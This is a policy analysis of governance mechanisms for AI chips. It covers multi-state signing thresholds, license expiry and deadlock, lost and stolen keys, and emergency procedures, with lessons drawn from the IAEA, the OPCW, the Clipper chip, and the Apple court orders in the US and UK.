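
Petrie and colleagues argue that the verification-only version would give states no new coercive power. Owners would know what each proof revealed and could refuse an unlawful demand, and a determined government can already carry out surveillance without these chips.

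This is only partly convincing. If the United States sold chips only to companies that proved what they were training, the provider would still lose its next order by refusing. The two versions also use the same hardware. If the chips must install regular firmware updates to keep running, an update could turn a chip that only reports into one that refuses jobs. A verification-only design would therefore stay that way only as long as whoever issues the updates chose to keep it so, unless owners may decline updates. Aarne and Petrie consider letting owners decline, but then nobody could make them fix a security flaw.

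### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

Because a state can always leave, the agreement has to be worth more to each side than cheating. Aarne and Petrie model this as a choice facing two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an uncontrolled AI race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the first cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth *W*(1 − *p*)*q* on average. The agreement is stable if this value is less than 1.

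| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | The agreement is stable if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the first row reasonable and think monitoring could catch cheating early enough to keep *q* below 74%. They support the 10% figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They expect the risk to be higher without coordination. But the model depends on what the two governments believe, so a president who thought the danger negligible and victory immensely valuable would cheat.

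Anyone who reuses the model will need to correct two errors. The main text assumes that winning is worth *at least* 1.5 times as much as the agreement, but the calculation requires *at most* 1.5 times. The appendix also gives 1/*W* as the chance of catastrophe above which cheating is never worthwhile, where *W* is the value of winning relative to the agreement, but the model's own inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. When *W* is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, while the printed formula gives 67%. When *W* is 4, the correct threshold is 75% and the printed formula gives only 25%, which could make a fragile agreement look safe.

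The assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe also makes the agreement look better, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74% in the first row would fall to 61%.

Verification-only agreements would probably be more stable than enforced rules. If one side cheated, the other could respond immediately because its own chips would have no locks. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could build up a lead while its rival's chips were still locked. But without locks, both sides could start all the forbidden work within days of the agreement breaking down.

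Either kind of agreement also has to cover undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that, as violations required less computing power, finding hidden data centers would be the first task to become unworkable. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. A secret data center the size of the provider's fleet would therefore be close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

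### Findings, judgments and enforcement in arms control

Both the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) separate fact-finding from judging states.

| Task | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Inspectors on its staff | Inspectors on its staff |
| Judging non-compliance | Board of Governors (35 states) | Executive Council (41 states) and the conference of all members |
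| Enforcement | The Board can suspend benefits; the UN Security Council can impose sanctions | The conference can suspend a member's rights; the gravest cases go to the UN |

In North Korea's case in 1993, the powers stayed divided, with inspectors supplying the evidence and governments judging it. North Korea had declared separating plutonium once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February, and North Korea refused. On April 1 the agency's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea in May to cooperate. This sound division produced a credible finding but did not make anyone act on it. The Council imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

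Syria's use of chemical weapons strained the division of roles at the OPCW. The organization's fact-finding mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint investigation with the UN named those responsible until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify the attackers. Russia objected that this judgment belonged to the Security Council. The staff later attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The 2018 vote was probably justified, since the veto had left no international investigator to assign blame. But it meant the staff were now accusing a government as well as describing events, which made it easier for that government's allies to dismiss their work as political.

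An international body's staff should report facts, such as that 500 named chips have not answered an attestation challenge since March 3, and a council of states should decide whether they show a violation. The council also needs a rule for starting an inspection when members disagree. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation. Random inspections of chips would avoid that problem because no state would have to accuse another.

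An international body that issued licenses for chips could switch off a data center, a power that neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has over reactors or chemical plants. If its staff ran the issuing server and refused licenses based on their own findings, they would be stopping a country's computers over a technical result that no government had judged. The staff should therefore hold the verifier's key, and the council should control any key that can exclude a fleet.

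### Building and hosting equipment that rivals trust

In the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined how rival states could check each other even if their armies and intelligence agencies used AI chips for secret work. They judged that states could not yet verify rules for computing in data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort.

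According to the study, outsiders can't completely check the most advanced chips, because inspectors would have to destroy a chip to examine its whole structure and its makers would resist sharing trade secrets. Harack and colleagues see more political promise in placing simpler devices around the AI chips, for example to record network traffic. Such a device doesn't need the newest manufacturing technology, so rivals could build it together in an older factory, perhaps after only several months of focused work. Petrie and colleagues say early flexHEG systems might take a similar form, with a custom network card doing the guarantee processor's job for a whole server.

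To check a training run, the recording device would publish a fingerprint of the data that passed through it. The state under inspection would later take the original data to a neutral data center. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprint, test whether the run had followed the rules, report the result and erase the data. The rival state would not see the data or have to reveal what it had tested for.

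A country aligned with neither side could host this data center. Both sides would inspect the equipment and control the doors, so nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe the machines if someone attacked the building. The host could still seize the site by force. Harack and colleagues suggest having several sites in different countries so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close one. They also warn that protecting such a site against the most capable attackers involves security problems with no publicly known solution.

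If the agreement uses licenses and a rival controls the license server, a state that leaves would stop receiving licenses and could lose the use of its chips. A state could instead run the server itself while its rivals monitored every license it issued. It could then leave at any time and its chips would keep working. A government that feared a remote shutdown would probably accept only the second arrangement.

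### What a foreign signature is worth

Rivals could build the recording devices together, but the AI chips come from a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to make them. Gomes (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026) points out that chip-level rules would therefore depend on the cooperation of very few companies, essentially Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacturing.

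This concentration helps inspectors, who could track every new chip from a handful of factories. But it also gives some keyholders more power than others. Suppose the provider's country holds one of three policy keys and the United States holds another. If Nvidia alone controls the firmware key, it could release firmware that accepts policies without the provider's country's signature, and the US government could order it to do so. Requiring that signature would then give the provider's country little more protection than a promise.

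If the chip's permanent startup program requires the foreign signature, Nvidia can't remove that requirement after delivery. But it could omit the requirement from its next generation of chips, or the United States could refuse to export replacements, so the signature would protect the provider only until it needed new chips. The American key has no such time limit, because the United States also controls the supply of Nvidia's chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing them without guarantee processors, though its rivals would have time to react.

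As one remedy, Harack and colleagues discuss putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A hidden weakness in one processor would then not be enough to break the rules. In their example, this raises the cost of the security hardware from about 5% to 10%. But either bloc could secretly design its processor to disagree on command, which would lock the other bloc's chips. Harack and colleagues recount that Pakistan's government worried about a similar risk when the United States considered helping it secure its nuclear arsenal. It feared that the technology might let Washington block the use of its weapons.

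Nvidia could run the servers, but a rival state would have little reason to accept its reports. Gomes proposes regional attestation authorities under organizations such as the African Union, ASEAN (in Southeast Asia) and Mercosur (in South America), so that rich countries would not do all the checking. A regional authority could run its own landmark servers and expose an American operator that reported false reply times. Like any outside verifier, the authority would still rely on Nvidia's certificates and expected firmware values.

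### The six abuses under each design

The table shows who could commit each abuse alone under these designs and under the national one, in which BIS signs the policy and Nvidia runs the servers. It again leaves firmware aside. For the shared-key design, it assumes that every key-holding state must sign a policy but a license from any one of them is enough to run a chip. Aarne and Petrie describe this kind of license as a way to stop anyone from disabling a chip unless all those states agree.

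| Abuse | BIS signs, Nvidia operates | Several states share keys | One international body | Mutual verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule change | Nvidia, until a re-check | No state | The body | No state, because the chips enforce no rules |
| Selective denial | Nvidia by stalling; BIS by openly refusing a fleet | No state | The body | Nobody |
| Forged license | Nvidia, for listed chips | Any key-holding state | The body | Nobody, because there are no licenses |
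| False clean report | Nvidia, until a re-check | Any key-holding state | The body | A state that has tampered with its own chips |
| False accusation | Nvidia, until a re-check | Any key-holding state | The body | Any state |
| Mass shutdown | Nvidia or BIS | No state, while the current policy is valid | The body, or a host that seizes its servers | Nobody |

Shared keys protect the provider much better than the national design. If the United States refused to renew the provider's licenses because of a trade dispute, the provider could get them from its own government. But that government could also license 500 smuggled chips for its own army. If the key holders sent one another a copy of every license, and the chips accepted only licenses in that shared record, the other holders would see any license issued for an unlisted chip. Requiring every state to sign each license would prevent one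 government from licensing smuggled chips alone, but any state could then shut down the whole fleet by refusing to sign.

The international body does worst because a single organization could commit every abuse, as it could if BIS ran everything. Its staff would, however, have less reason than BIS's to favor one country. Dividing the body between inspectors and a council, as the IAEA does, would remove much of the danger, because the inspectors could not exclude a fleet and the council would need their help to invent a measurement. An outside laboratory should still re-check a sample of the inspectors' work, as it would re-check Nvidia's.

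Mutual verification is the easiest design for a rival to accept because it removes the danger of denial and shutdown, but it is also the weakest against smuggling. If the provider secretly sold 500 chips, other states might notice that the chips had stopped reporting, but the buyer could use them until they wore out. BIS would gain better evidence for its export controls, but no new way to stop a chip.

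These differences suggest that shared keys would suit allies that want to control smuggling, while mutual verification would suit rivals that want to limit AI training. In both cases, an international body would be more useful for establishing facts than for holding the only key.

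## Setting signature thresholds and planning for deadlock, lost keys and emergencies

If several states share the policy keys, they have to agree on how many must sign. If the number is too low, a few corrupt or coerced signers can change the rules for every chip. If it is too high, one lost key or quarrel can stop all 10,000 of the cloud provider's chips. BIS would face the same choice if it divided its root key among several officials.

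### How a chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne's short program for flexHEG accepts an update once it counts valid signatures from *k* of the *n* signers on its list, which pairs each signer's name with a public key. It skips duplicates and names not on the list.

Suppose the list names five states and *k* is 3. An update arrives with two signatures from Japan, one from the Netherlands and one from a state that is not on the list. The chip counts only two listed states, so it rejects the update.

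The program checks for duplicate names but not duplicate keys. If the list contained the same public key under two names, the holder of the matching private key would count as two signers. The Update Framework (TUF) avoids this by deriving each key's identifier from the key itself, and chips should do the same.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the firmware might require signatures from four of the five states, while changing the time limit for location checks within a fixed range, such as eight to twelve milliseconds, might require three. The chip must be able to tell the two kinds of change apart, or someone could present a major change as a minor one. A program can easily check that a new time limit falls within the range.

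Some organizations rely on people to classify proposed changes correctly. Arbitrum DAO is an online organization whose members vote on changes to several blockchains (shared records of transactions). *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires proposers to label each change as constitutional or not, but only recommends that members vote against a proposal with the wrong label.

### Updates that change the signers

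An update can also change who may sign later updates. If any three of five states could approve such an update, those three could remove the other two and lower *k* to 1. Changing the list of signers should therefore require at least as many signatures as any other change, for example four of five.

TUF also requires a new list to have enough signatures under both the old rules and the new ones. If the old list requires two signatures and the new list requires three, the new list must be signed by two keys from the old list and three from the new one. The old keys' signatures show that the change is authorized, and the new keys' signatures show that the incoming signers can sign. Without signatures from the new keys, a typing error could give control to a key that nobody has.

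A chip that has been in a warehouse for a year can catch up by installing each missing list in order, because even an expired list can authorize the next one. But a thief who collected enough retired keys could sign a false list for that chip, so signers should destroy their old keys.

### Unanimity or a supermajority

Aarne and Petrie start from a design in which a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign every change. This prevents any approver from using the chips against another, but it also means that a new restriction passes only if the approver least worried about the risk accepts it. Adding approvers makes agreement slower and rarer. Smaller states could share one approver's key, which would give them some say without giving each a veto.

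Under a supermajority rule, most states can together overrule a holdout, but they can also combine against one state. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state. The majority might also threaten to pass such a rule to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, though a state might accept majority rule if it could not predict whether it would be outvoted.

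Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes the same problem among people who distrust each other but have to cooperate. Giving every member a veto can paralyze the group, but the right threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block action.

If *b* of the *n* signers refuse, *n* − *b* remain, and the change fails if that is fewer than the *k* required. The smallest minority that can block a change is therefore *n* − *k* + 1 signers. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Under a three-of-five rule, two refusals still leave three willing signers, so a state that relied on their formula and negotiated for two of the five votes would not have the veto it expected.

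Arbitrum DAO's rules are consistent with the corrected formula. Its Security Council has 12 members, and nine must sign, so four can block a decision. The constitution recommends that no organization have more than three seats, so that none can veto a decision.

A single vacancy upsets this balance because nine of the remaining 11 members must then sign, which lets an organization with three seats block everything. Filling vacancies quickly is safer than lowering *k* automatically, which would prevent such blocking but also let an attacker gain control by driving signers out.

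### Permitting and forbidding

The right threshold also depends on whether a signature permits or forbids something. A license permits a chip to run, and Petrie and colleagues consider licenses that need a signature from any one of several governments, a majority, or all of them.

| States that must sign a license | States needed to license a smuggled chip | States needed to stop a compliant chip |
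|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five states must sign a chip's license, any one of them can disable the chip by withholding its signature, but if one signature is enough, all five must withhold theirs. By contrast, requiring all five signatures for a new restriction makes the restriction hard to impose, because any one state can block it.

Designers should therefore require few signatures for a license and many for a restriction if they worry most about wrongful shutdowns, and do the opposite if they worry most about secret training runs. Probably no one would want to require unanimity for everything, because that would make it hard to add a rule but easy to stop every chip.

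The power to stop a change can also go to a separate group. ENS DAO, an organization that governs a blockchain naming system, has an eight-member council that can cancel malicious proposals if four members sign. The council's mandate does not include making proposals. A similar group could cancel a new chip policy before it took effect, leaving the old one in force. But if the canceled policy would have closed a dangerous loophole, the loophole would stay open. A cancellation should therefore lapse after a few weeks unless a larger group confirms it.

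### The odds with five signers

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five signers has a 5% chance each year of being subverted, for example by a thief who copies its key. Each also has a separate 5% chance of becoming unavailable for the rest of the year, for example by losing its key. If these events are independent, the threshold determines the chance of abuse (enough signers are subverted to approve something) and the chance of lockout (too few signers are left to approve anything).

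| Signatures needed | Yearly chance of abuse | Yearly chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five signatures keeps both risks small. This threshold matches Shamir's recommendation for protecting a key, *n* = 2*k* − 1, where any *k* of *n* pieces can recover the key. His scheme divides one key into pieces instead of giving each signer a separate key, but the arithmetic is the same. The group can lose two of the five pieces and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two pieces learns nothing about it.

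Experts have made the mistake in the bottom row of the table. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier on Security, November 2025) reported that an international association of cryptographers had to void its own election because one of three trustees lost his part of the key needed to read the result. The system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. The association decided to repeat the election with a two-of-three rule, which tolerates one lost key but lets two trustees collude. As a commenter on the post suggested, a three-of-five rule would have been better, because it prevents two trustees from colluding and still works if two lose their keys.

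The table understates the risk of lockout because a subverted signer can also refuse to sign. Counting subverted signers as well as unavailable ones raises the risk from 0.12% to about 0.8% when three of five signatures are required, and from 22.6% to about 40% when all five are.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that one event subverts all five signers, such as a flaw in a signing device they all use. With a three-of-five threshold, the risk of abuse then rises almost tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures would reduce it only to 1.0% and make lockout far more likely. When signers share a weakness like this, the designer should remove it rather than raise the threshold.

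### When nobody signs

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a policy expires after a set period, such as three months, and chips lock if they have not installed a new one. Without expiry, owners could ignore stricter rules. But if the signers disagree about the next policy, every chip will stop, and each signer with a veto can demand concessions for its signature. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down only its rivals' chips.

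Even when nobody disagrees, expiry can also stop a chip whose clock is wrong. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that a device whose clock is too far ahead will treat valid files as expired. If the clock is too far behind, an attacker can make the device accept old files.

Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a shutdown, since AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major power. That view is easier to defend if the shutdown affects research chips but not those running hospitals' software.

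*Extending the old policy* is a milder response. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, such as a majority, keep the current policy in force while talks continue. This group could not add new rules, but it could undermine a new agreement. Suppose all five states sign a stricter policy after a serious accident. If one signature is enough for an extension, one state could secretly extend the old policy and use it in a hidden data center. The chips there could not detect that a newer policy existed.

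Requiring a majority makes this harder, but it also lets a smaller group block extensions. With three approvers and a two-signature rule, any two could refuse to extend the policy until the third met their demands. Chips could instead attest to which policy they are running, although a state could claim that the chips in its hidden data center had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting policies. They leave the details to future research.

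Instead of locking, chips could also fall back on a baseline ruleset that guarantees a minimum of computing. Petrie and colleagues would allow small clusters with little outside bandwidth, and specific jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards on. The provider could then keep serving customers who use approved models while the states negotiated, but it could not train a large new model. States might also accept majority voting more readily if losing a vote did not mean losing all use of their chips.

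The minimum creates permanent risks. Nobody could withdraw approval from a model that later proved dangerous or force owners to fix loopholes. If one state could sign these approvals alone, it could exempt its own projects from the rules. Irreversible approvals should therefore require more signatures than any other decision. Aarne and Petrie also expect the minimum to be very difficult to build into early chips.

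A *grace period* covers shorter interruptions. Petrie recommends making licenses last long enough, perhaps days, for operators to restore communication by other means, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the site. But a few days would rarely be enough to settle a political dispute, and longer licenses also let smuggled chips run longer.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a design with voluntary updates, which avoids the problem because a deadlock would leave the existing rules in place. But owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom, so the signers could never tighten a rule that turned out to be too weak.

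These measures work best together. A policy could last 90 days, with talks on the next one starting at least 30 days before it expires. If the talks fail, three of the five states could extend the policy once for another 90 days, in a signed public notice. After that, chips would fall back to the guaranteed minimum, or to a fraction of their normal speed if they were too old to support that minimum. This would give negotiators at least 120 days and make it harder for any one state to gain from delay.

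### Lost keys

Requiring many signatures to change the list of signers protects the list, but it also makes lost keys harder to replace. If a change takes four of five signatures, one lost key leaves exactly enough signers to replace it. If a second key is lost before the first is replaced, the three remaining signers can never change the list.

One solution is to treat replacing a signer's key differently from replacing the signer. Three signatures could approve a new key for an existing signer after a 30-day wait. Three corrupt signers might abuse this by claiming that the other two had lost their keys, so an objection signed with the old key should cancel the change. Replacing the key would then require four signatures, because an objection would mean that either the claim was false or a thief had the key. Arbitrum DAO lets council members replace their own signing keys, but each replacement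 must go through waiting periods.

Using keys regularly reveals losses early. In a 2023 mailing-list discussion, Justin Cappos, one of TUF's designers, said that most organizations have about five root keys and require two or three signatures. They usually keep the keys on small hardware devices, for example in a safe, and use them every six months or so, mainly to check that none is missing.

Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every key that can sign licenses, the chips would be permanently disabled. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy a thief could steal. A signer could use Shamir's method to divide its backup into three pieces, any two of which restore the key. It could also issue new pieces from time to time without changing the key. Old pieces don't work with new ones, so a thief who stole one piece before a reissue and another after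 it couldn't restore the key.

### Stolen keys

A thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, so the signer may not notice. If the signers learn of the theft while the thief has fewer than *k* keys, they can replace the stolen keys in the usual way.

If the thief has *k* keys or more, remote recovery may be impossible. *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction* (Xu, 2023), which started the discussion that Cappos joined, describes what this could mean for a carmaker. The thief signs a false list of keys, and the cars accept it. The carmaker can't send a corrected list because the cars now accept only lists signed with the thief's keys. The carmaker then has to recall perhaps millions of cars.

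Xu suggested letting the cars return to their first list of trusted keys. Cappos objected that the cars would then have to trust their oldest keys forever, even if those keys later proved weak. This objection is even stronger for AI chips, because a smuggler with a few old keys would want to reset a chip so that it accepted them again.

Replacing keys regularly also stops a thief from collecting them slowly. In the example with five signers, suppose every subversion is a theft. If nobody replaces a key for five years, thieves have about an 8% chance of obtaining at least three keys. Replacing every key each year lowers that chance to about 0.6% over the same period. Replacement doesn't help against a bribed signer, who will also hold the new key.

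A key wired into Petrie's security blocks cannot be replaced regularly. Uptane warns that car computers too limited to process the list of keys likewise have "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". The 8% figure is more realistic for the security blocks than the 0.6% one, unless the manufacturer also wires in spare keys and a safe way to switch to them.

### Emergencies

A smuggler's chip can keep running after a stolen issuing key is revoked, because the smuggler can block the revocation notice until the 90-day batch approval expires. A shorter approval period makes revocation take effect sooner but requires officials to sign more often.

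It is easier to get security fixes to compliant owners. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license specify the oldest firmware version it works with. With 30-day licenses, the provider could put off installing a security fix for at most 30 days after the first licenses requiring it are issued.

An emergency procedure must specify who may act without the normal number of signatures, how long they may do so, and who reviews the decision. The table shows a proposed procedure for five states that normally need three signatures to approve a fleet and all five to tighten the policy.

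| Emergency | Who may act at once | What they may do | Time limit | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the issuing key | Any one state | Suspend the key and activate a standby issuer | 3 days, unless three states confirm | The other four states |
| Someone steals a state's key | That state | Withdraw its own key | Until the others approve a new one | The other four states |
| A new danger makes the policy too weak | Any four states | Tighten the policy without notice | 30 days, then the old policy returns | All five states, with a public report |
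| A fault stops compliant chips | Any one state | License chips on the last approved list | 7 days, once | Three other states and an outside laboratory |

A single state can safely suspend the issuing key for three days if chips renew their licenses at least a week before expiry. Even if the standby issuer failed, no license would expire during the suspension. If chips renewed only on the last day, the provider could lose the use of about 1,000 chips in those three days.

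The argument for letting one state *restore* chips is that wrongly restoring them would do less harm than wrongly stopping them. If the provider had secretly shipped 500 chips across the border, a corrupt state could let them run for an extra week, which is 3,500 chip-days of computing. A faulty policy that stopped the provider's whole fleet for the same week would lose 70,000 chip-days. The comparison changes if the chips are training a dangerous model, so no state should be able to restore a fleet alone if three states have suspended it for security reasons.

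The chips should enforce these limits themselves. If one state signs an emergency license for eight days, the chips should reject it, whatever reason the state gives. A state that has used its emergency power should also have to wait for the review to finish before using it again.

Arbitrum DAO, for comparison, lets nine of its 12 council members change the software immediately in an emergency, but they must later publish a full report explaining why. The organization's voters can take this emergency power away. The council's routine changes also need nine signatures, but they take effect only after waiting periods.

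ChainSecurity's audit *Security Council AIP* describes an earlier version of these rules in which routine changes needed only seven signatures. Raising the threshold to nine made it harder to approve a bad change, but it also reduced the number of members needed to block a good one from six to four.

The council still decides what counts as an emergency, and the constitution requires it to publish its report "at an appropriate time" but sets no deadline. An agreement on chips should list the events that qualify as emergencies and set a deadline for the report, such as 14 days. ICANN's experience in 2020 is a good reason to do this in advance, because nobody had clearly defined when its emergency plan applied.

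Signers also have to be reachable. *Security Council Members*, a list of duties for Arbitrum's council, includes being available in an emergency and taking part in security drills. It also calls for members spread across time zones and organizations, each with a hardware device used only for this role. States that share chip keys would need similar arrangements, including a deputy for each signer, so that a state can still meet a three-day limit when its signer is away.

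## Finding out whether the separation is real

Requiring three of five signers to approve every policy protects nobody if one person can give orders to three of them. An assessor can read the rule in the chip's startup program, but a signature does not show whether the signer was free to refuse. Evidence of that has to come from outside the cryptography, from employers, courts, suppliers and budgets.

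### The Clipper chip's two escrow agents

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with a court order. The National Security Agency had developed it. To prevent misuse, the government split each chip's decryption key between two "escrow agents", offices that would store the halves and release them only for lawful wiretaps. Kammer (1994) explained the procedure to the Senate in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer*. He was deputy director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency and one of the two escrow agents.

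1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and its own secret key. Half of the key went to NIST and half to an office of the Treasury Department.
2. During a call, the chip sent an extra field with its serial number and the key for that call, which it had encrypted with its own secret key. It then encrypted the whole field with a "family key", which was the same in every chip.
3. Police with a wiretap order used the family key to read the serial number. They sent the number to both agents and certified that they had legal authority.
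4. Each agent sent its half to a special device, which combined the halves, recovered the key for the call and decrypted the conversation.

The method of splitting the key was sound. Each half was a string of 80 random bits, and the device produced the key by comparing the halves bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. Someone who knew all of one half could still only guess the key, as NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee.

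The weakness was that both agents answered to the president, since one was in Commerce and the other in the Treasury. The attorney general had written the rules for releasing the key halves and could change them without telling the public. Critics pointed out that a president could therefore have ordered both agents, secretly and lawfully, to hand over every key. The rules also gave no rights to the people whose calls the police heard, so a victim of a wrongful release would have had little recourse against the agents.

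The family key had the same defect. NIST told the senators that the Justice Department held one half and the FBI the other, but the FBI is part of the Justice Department. One company, Mykotronx, also programmed every chip, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), and the complete family key sat in a safe at the programming facility between production runs.

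Two agents were still better than one. A corrupt clerk at NIST, acting alone, could not have listened to anyone's calls, and the agents' records would have deterred a rogue detective. But the design did little to protect callers who feared the government as a whole.

By June 1994 officials were looking for escrow agents outside the cabinet departments. A month later the administration was backing away from the chip in favor of software escrow, according to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*. By early 1996 AT&T had sold at most 15,000 of its compatible telephone devices, some of them without a Clipper chip. Clipper failed partly because the escrow agents had a common superior, but also because the encryption method was secret and customers could buy other products that gave the government no key.

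BIS and NIST both belong to the Commerce Department, so the defect would return if BIS signed the policy for AI chips and NIST ran the laboratory that re-checks Nvidia's results. CAIS Action Fund rejects comparisons between Clipper and location checks because location software needs no new hardware and cannot read a customer's data. That is a fair answer to fears of eavesdropping, but any system that divides keys raises the question of who commands the key holders.

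An organization chart often shows a common superior. To check for one, an assessor can ask each party's lawyers to list everyone who could lawfully overrule the party's refusal to sign, and to say whether an order overruling it would become public. Congress will be on every American list, but it normally has to pass a public law. If an official who can act in secret appears on two lists, the assessor should count the two parties as one.

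### The 2016 order to Apple

A private company doesn't answer to a president, but a court can order it to use its keys. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search the husband's work iPhone but didn't have the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors asked a federal court to order Apple to help, and a judge did so the same day.

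The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, required Apple to disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay that software added between guesses. If the passcode had four digits, the FBI could then have tried all 10,000 possibilities in under 15 minutes.

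The order suggested that Apple supply "a signed iPhone Software file" containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would work only on that phone. The FBI could perhaps have written the software itself, but it needed Apple's signature because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed.

In the *Apple iPhone Access MOTION to COMPEL* (2016), prosecutors argued that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply with the Order" and should therefore have to obey. Apple's lawyers replied that the government wanted "a dangerous power that Congress and the American people have withheld", according to Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016).

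No higher court decided who was right. The government got into the phone without Apple's help in late March, and the judge withdrew the order on March 29, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. A month earlier, in a New York case, Orenstein (2016) had refused a similar request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. He found that it was not allowed under the All Writs Act, the old and very general statute that prosecutors relied on in both cases. The government appealed, but then someone supplied the passcode, according to the Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*.

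Nvidia's firmware key would expose it to the same kind of demand. A court could order Nvidia to produce firmware that works only on the cloud provider's 10,000 chips and either stops them or makes a few of them misreport their settings. Nvidia might well resist, as Apple did, but the law remains unsettled. The prosecutors' argument rested on Apple's ability to comply, so a vendor that is unable to sign firmware alone has a better defense than one that has only promised not to. If the chip's startup program also required a signature from a laboratory in Switzerland, an order to Nvidia would not be enough to get the firmware running.

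An assessor can test this by giving Nvidia's lawyers and engineers a mock order modeled on the one from 2016 and asking how long they would take to comply and whose help they would need. If they could comply in two weeks on their own, the assessor should treat the firmware key as available to any government that can compel Nvidia.

### The UK's secret notices

The British government's demands on Apple raise a harder problem, because a company may have to keep such an order secret. In January 2025 the government gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys for most iCloud data only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt it. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that recipients of these notices are under gagging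 orders, but news of this one leaked within weeks.

Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK in February 2025 and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes a court filing indicating that the demand covered iCloud customers worldwide. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* reports that the US director of national intelligence announced that August that the UK had agreed to drop the demand. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim, citing a "change in circumstances".

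*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) relays reports of a second notice, apparently limited to UK users, which Apple has also challenged. The government would not admit that any notice existed until the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected its case for secrecy on November 19, 2026. They have yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret, and new users in the UK still cannot turn the setting on.

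*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson defended the policy by comparing it with a judge's power to authorize a search of a criminal's home. The spokesperson said the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help. That requirement undermines the best defense against an order like the one in San Bernardino, which is to be unable to comply. A vendor that redesigned its chips so that it could no longer sign firmware alone might break the law in a country with similar powers.

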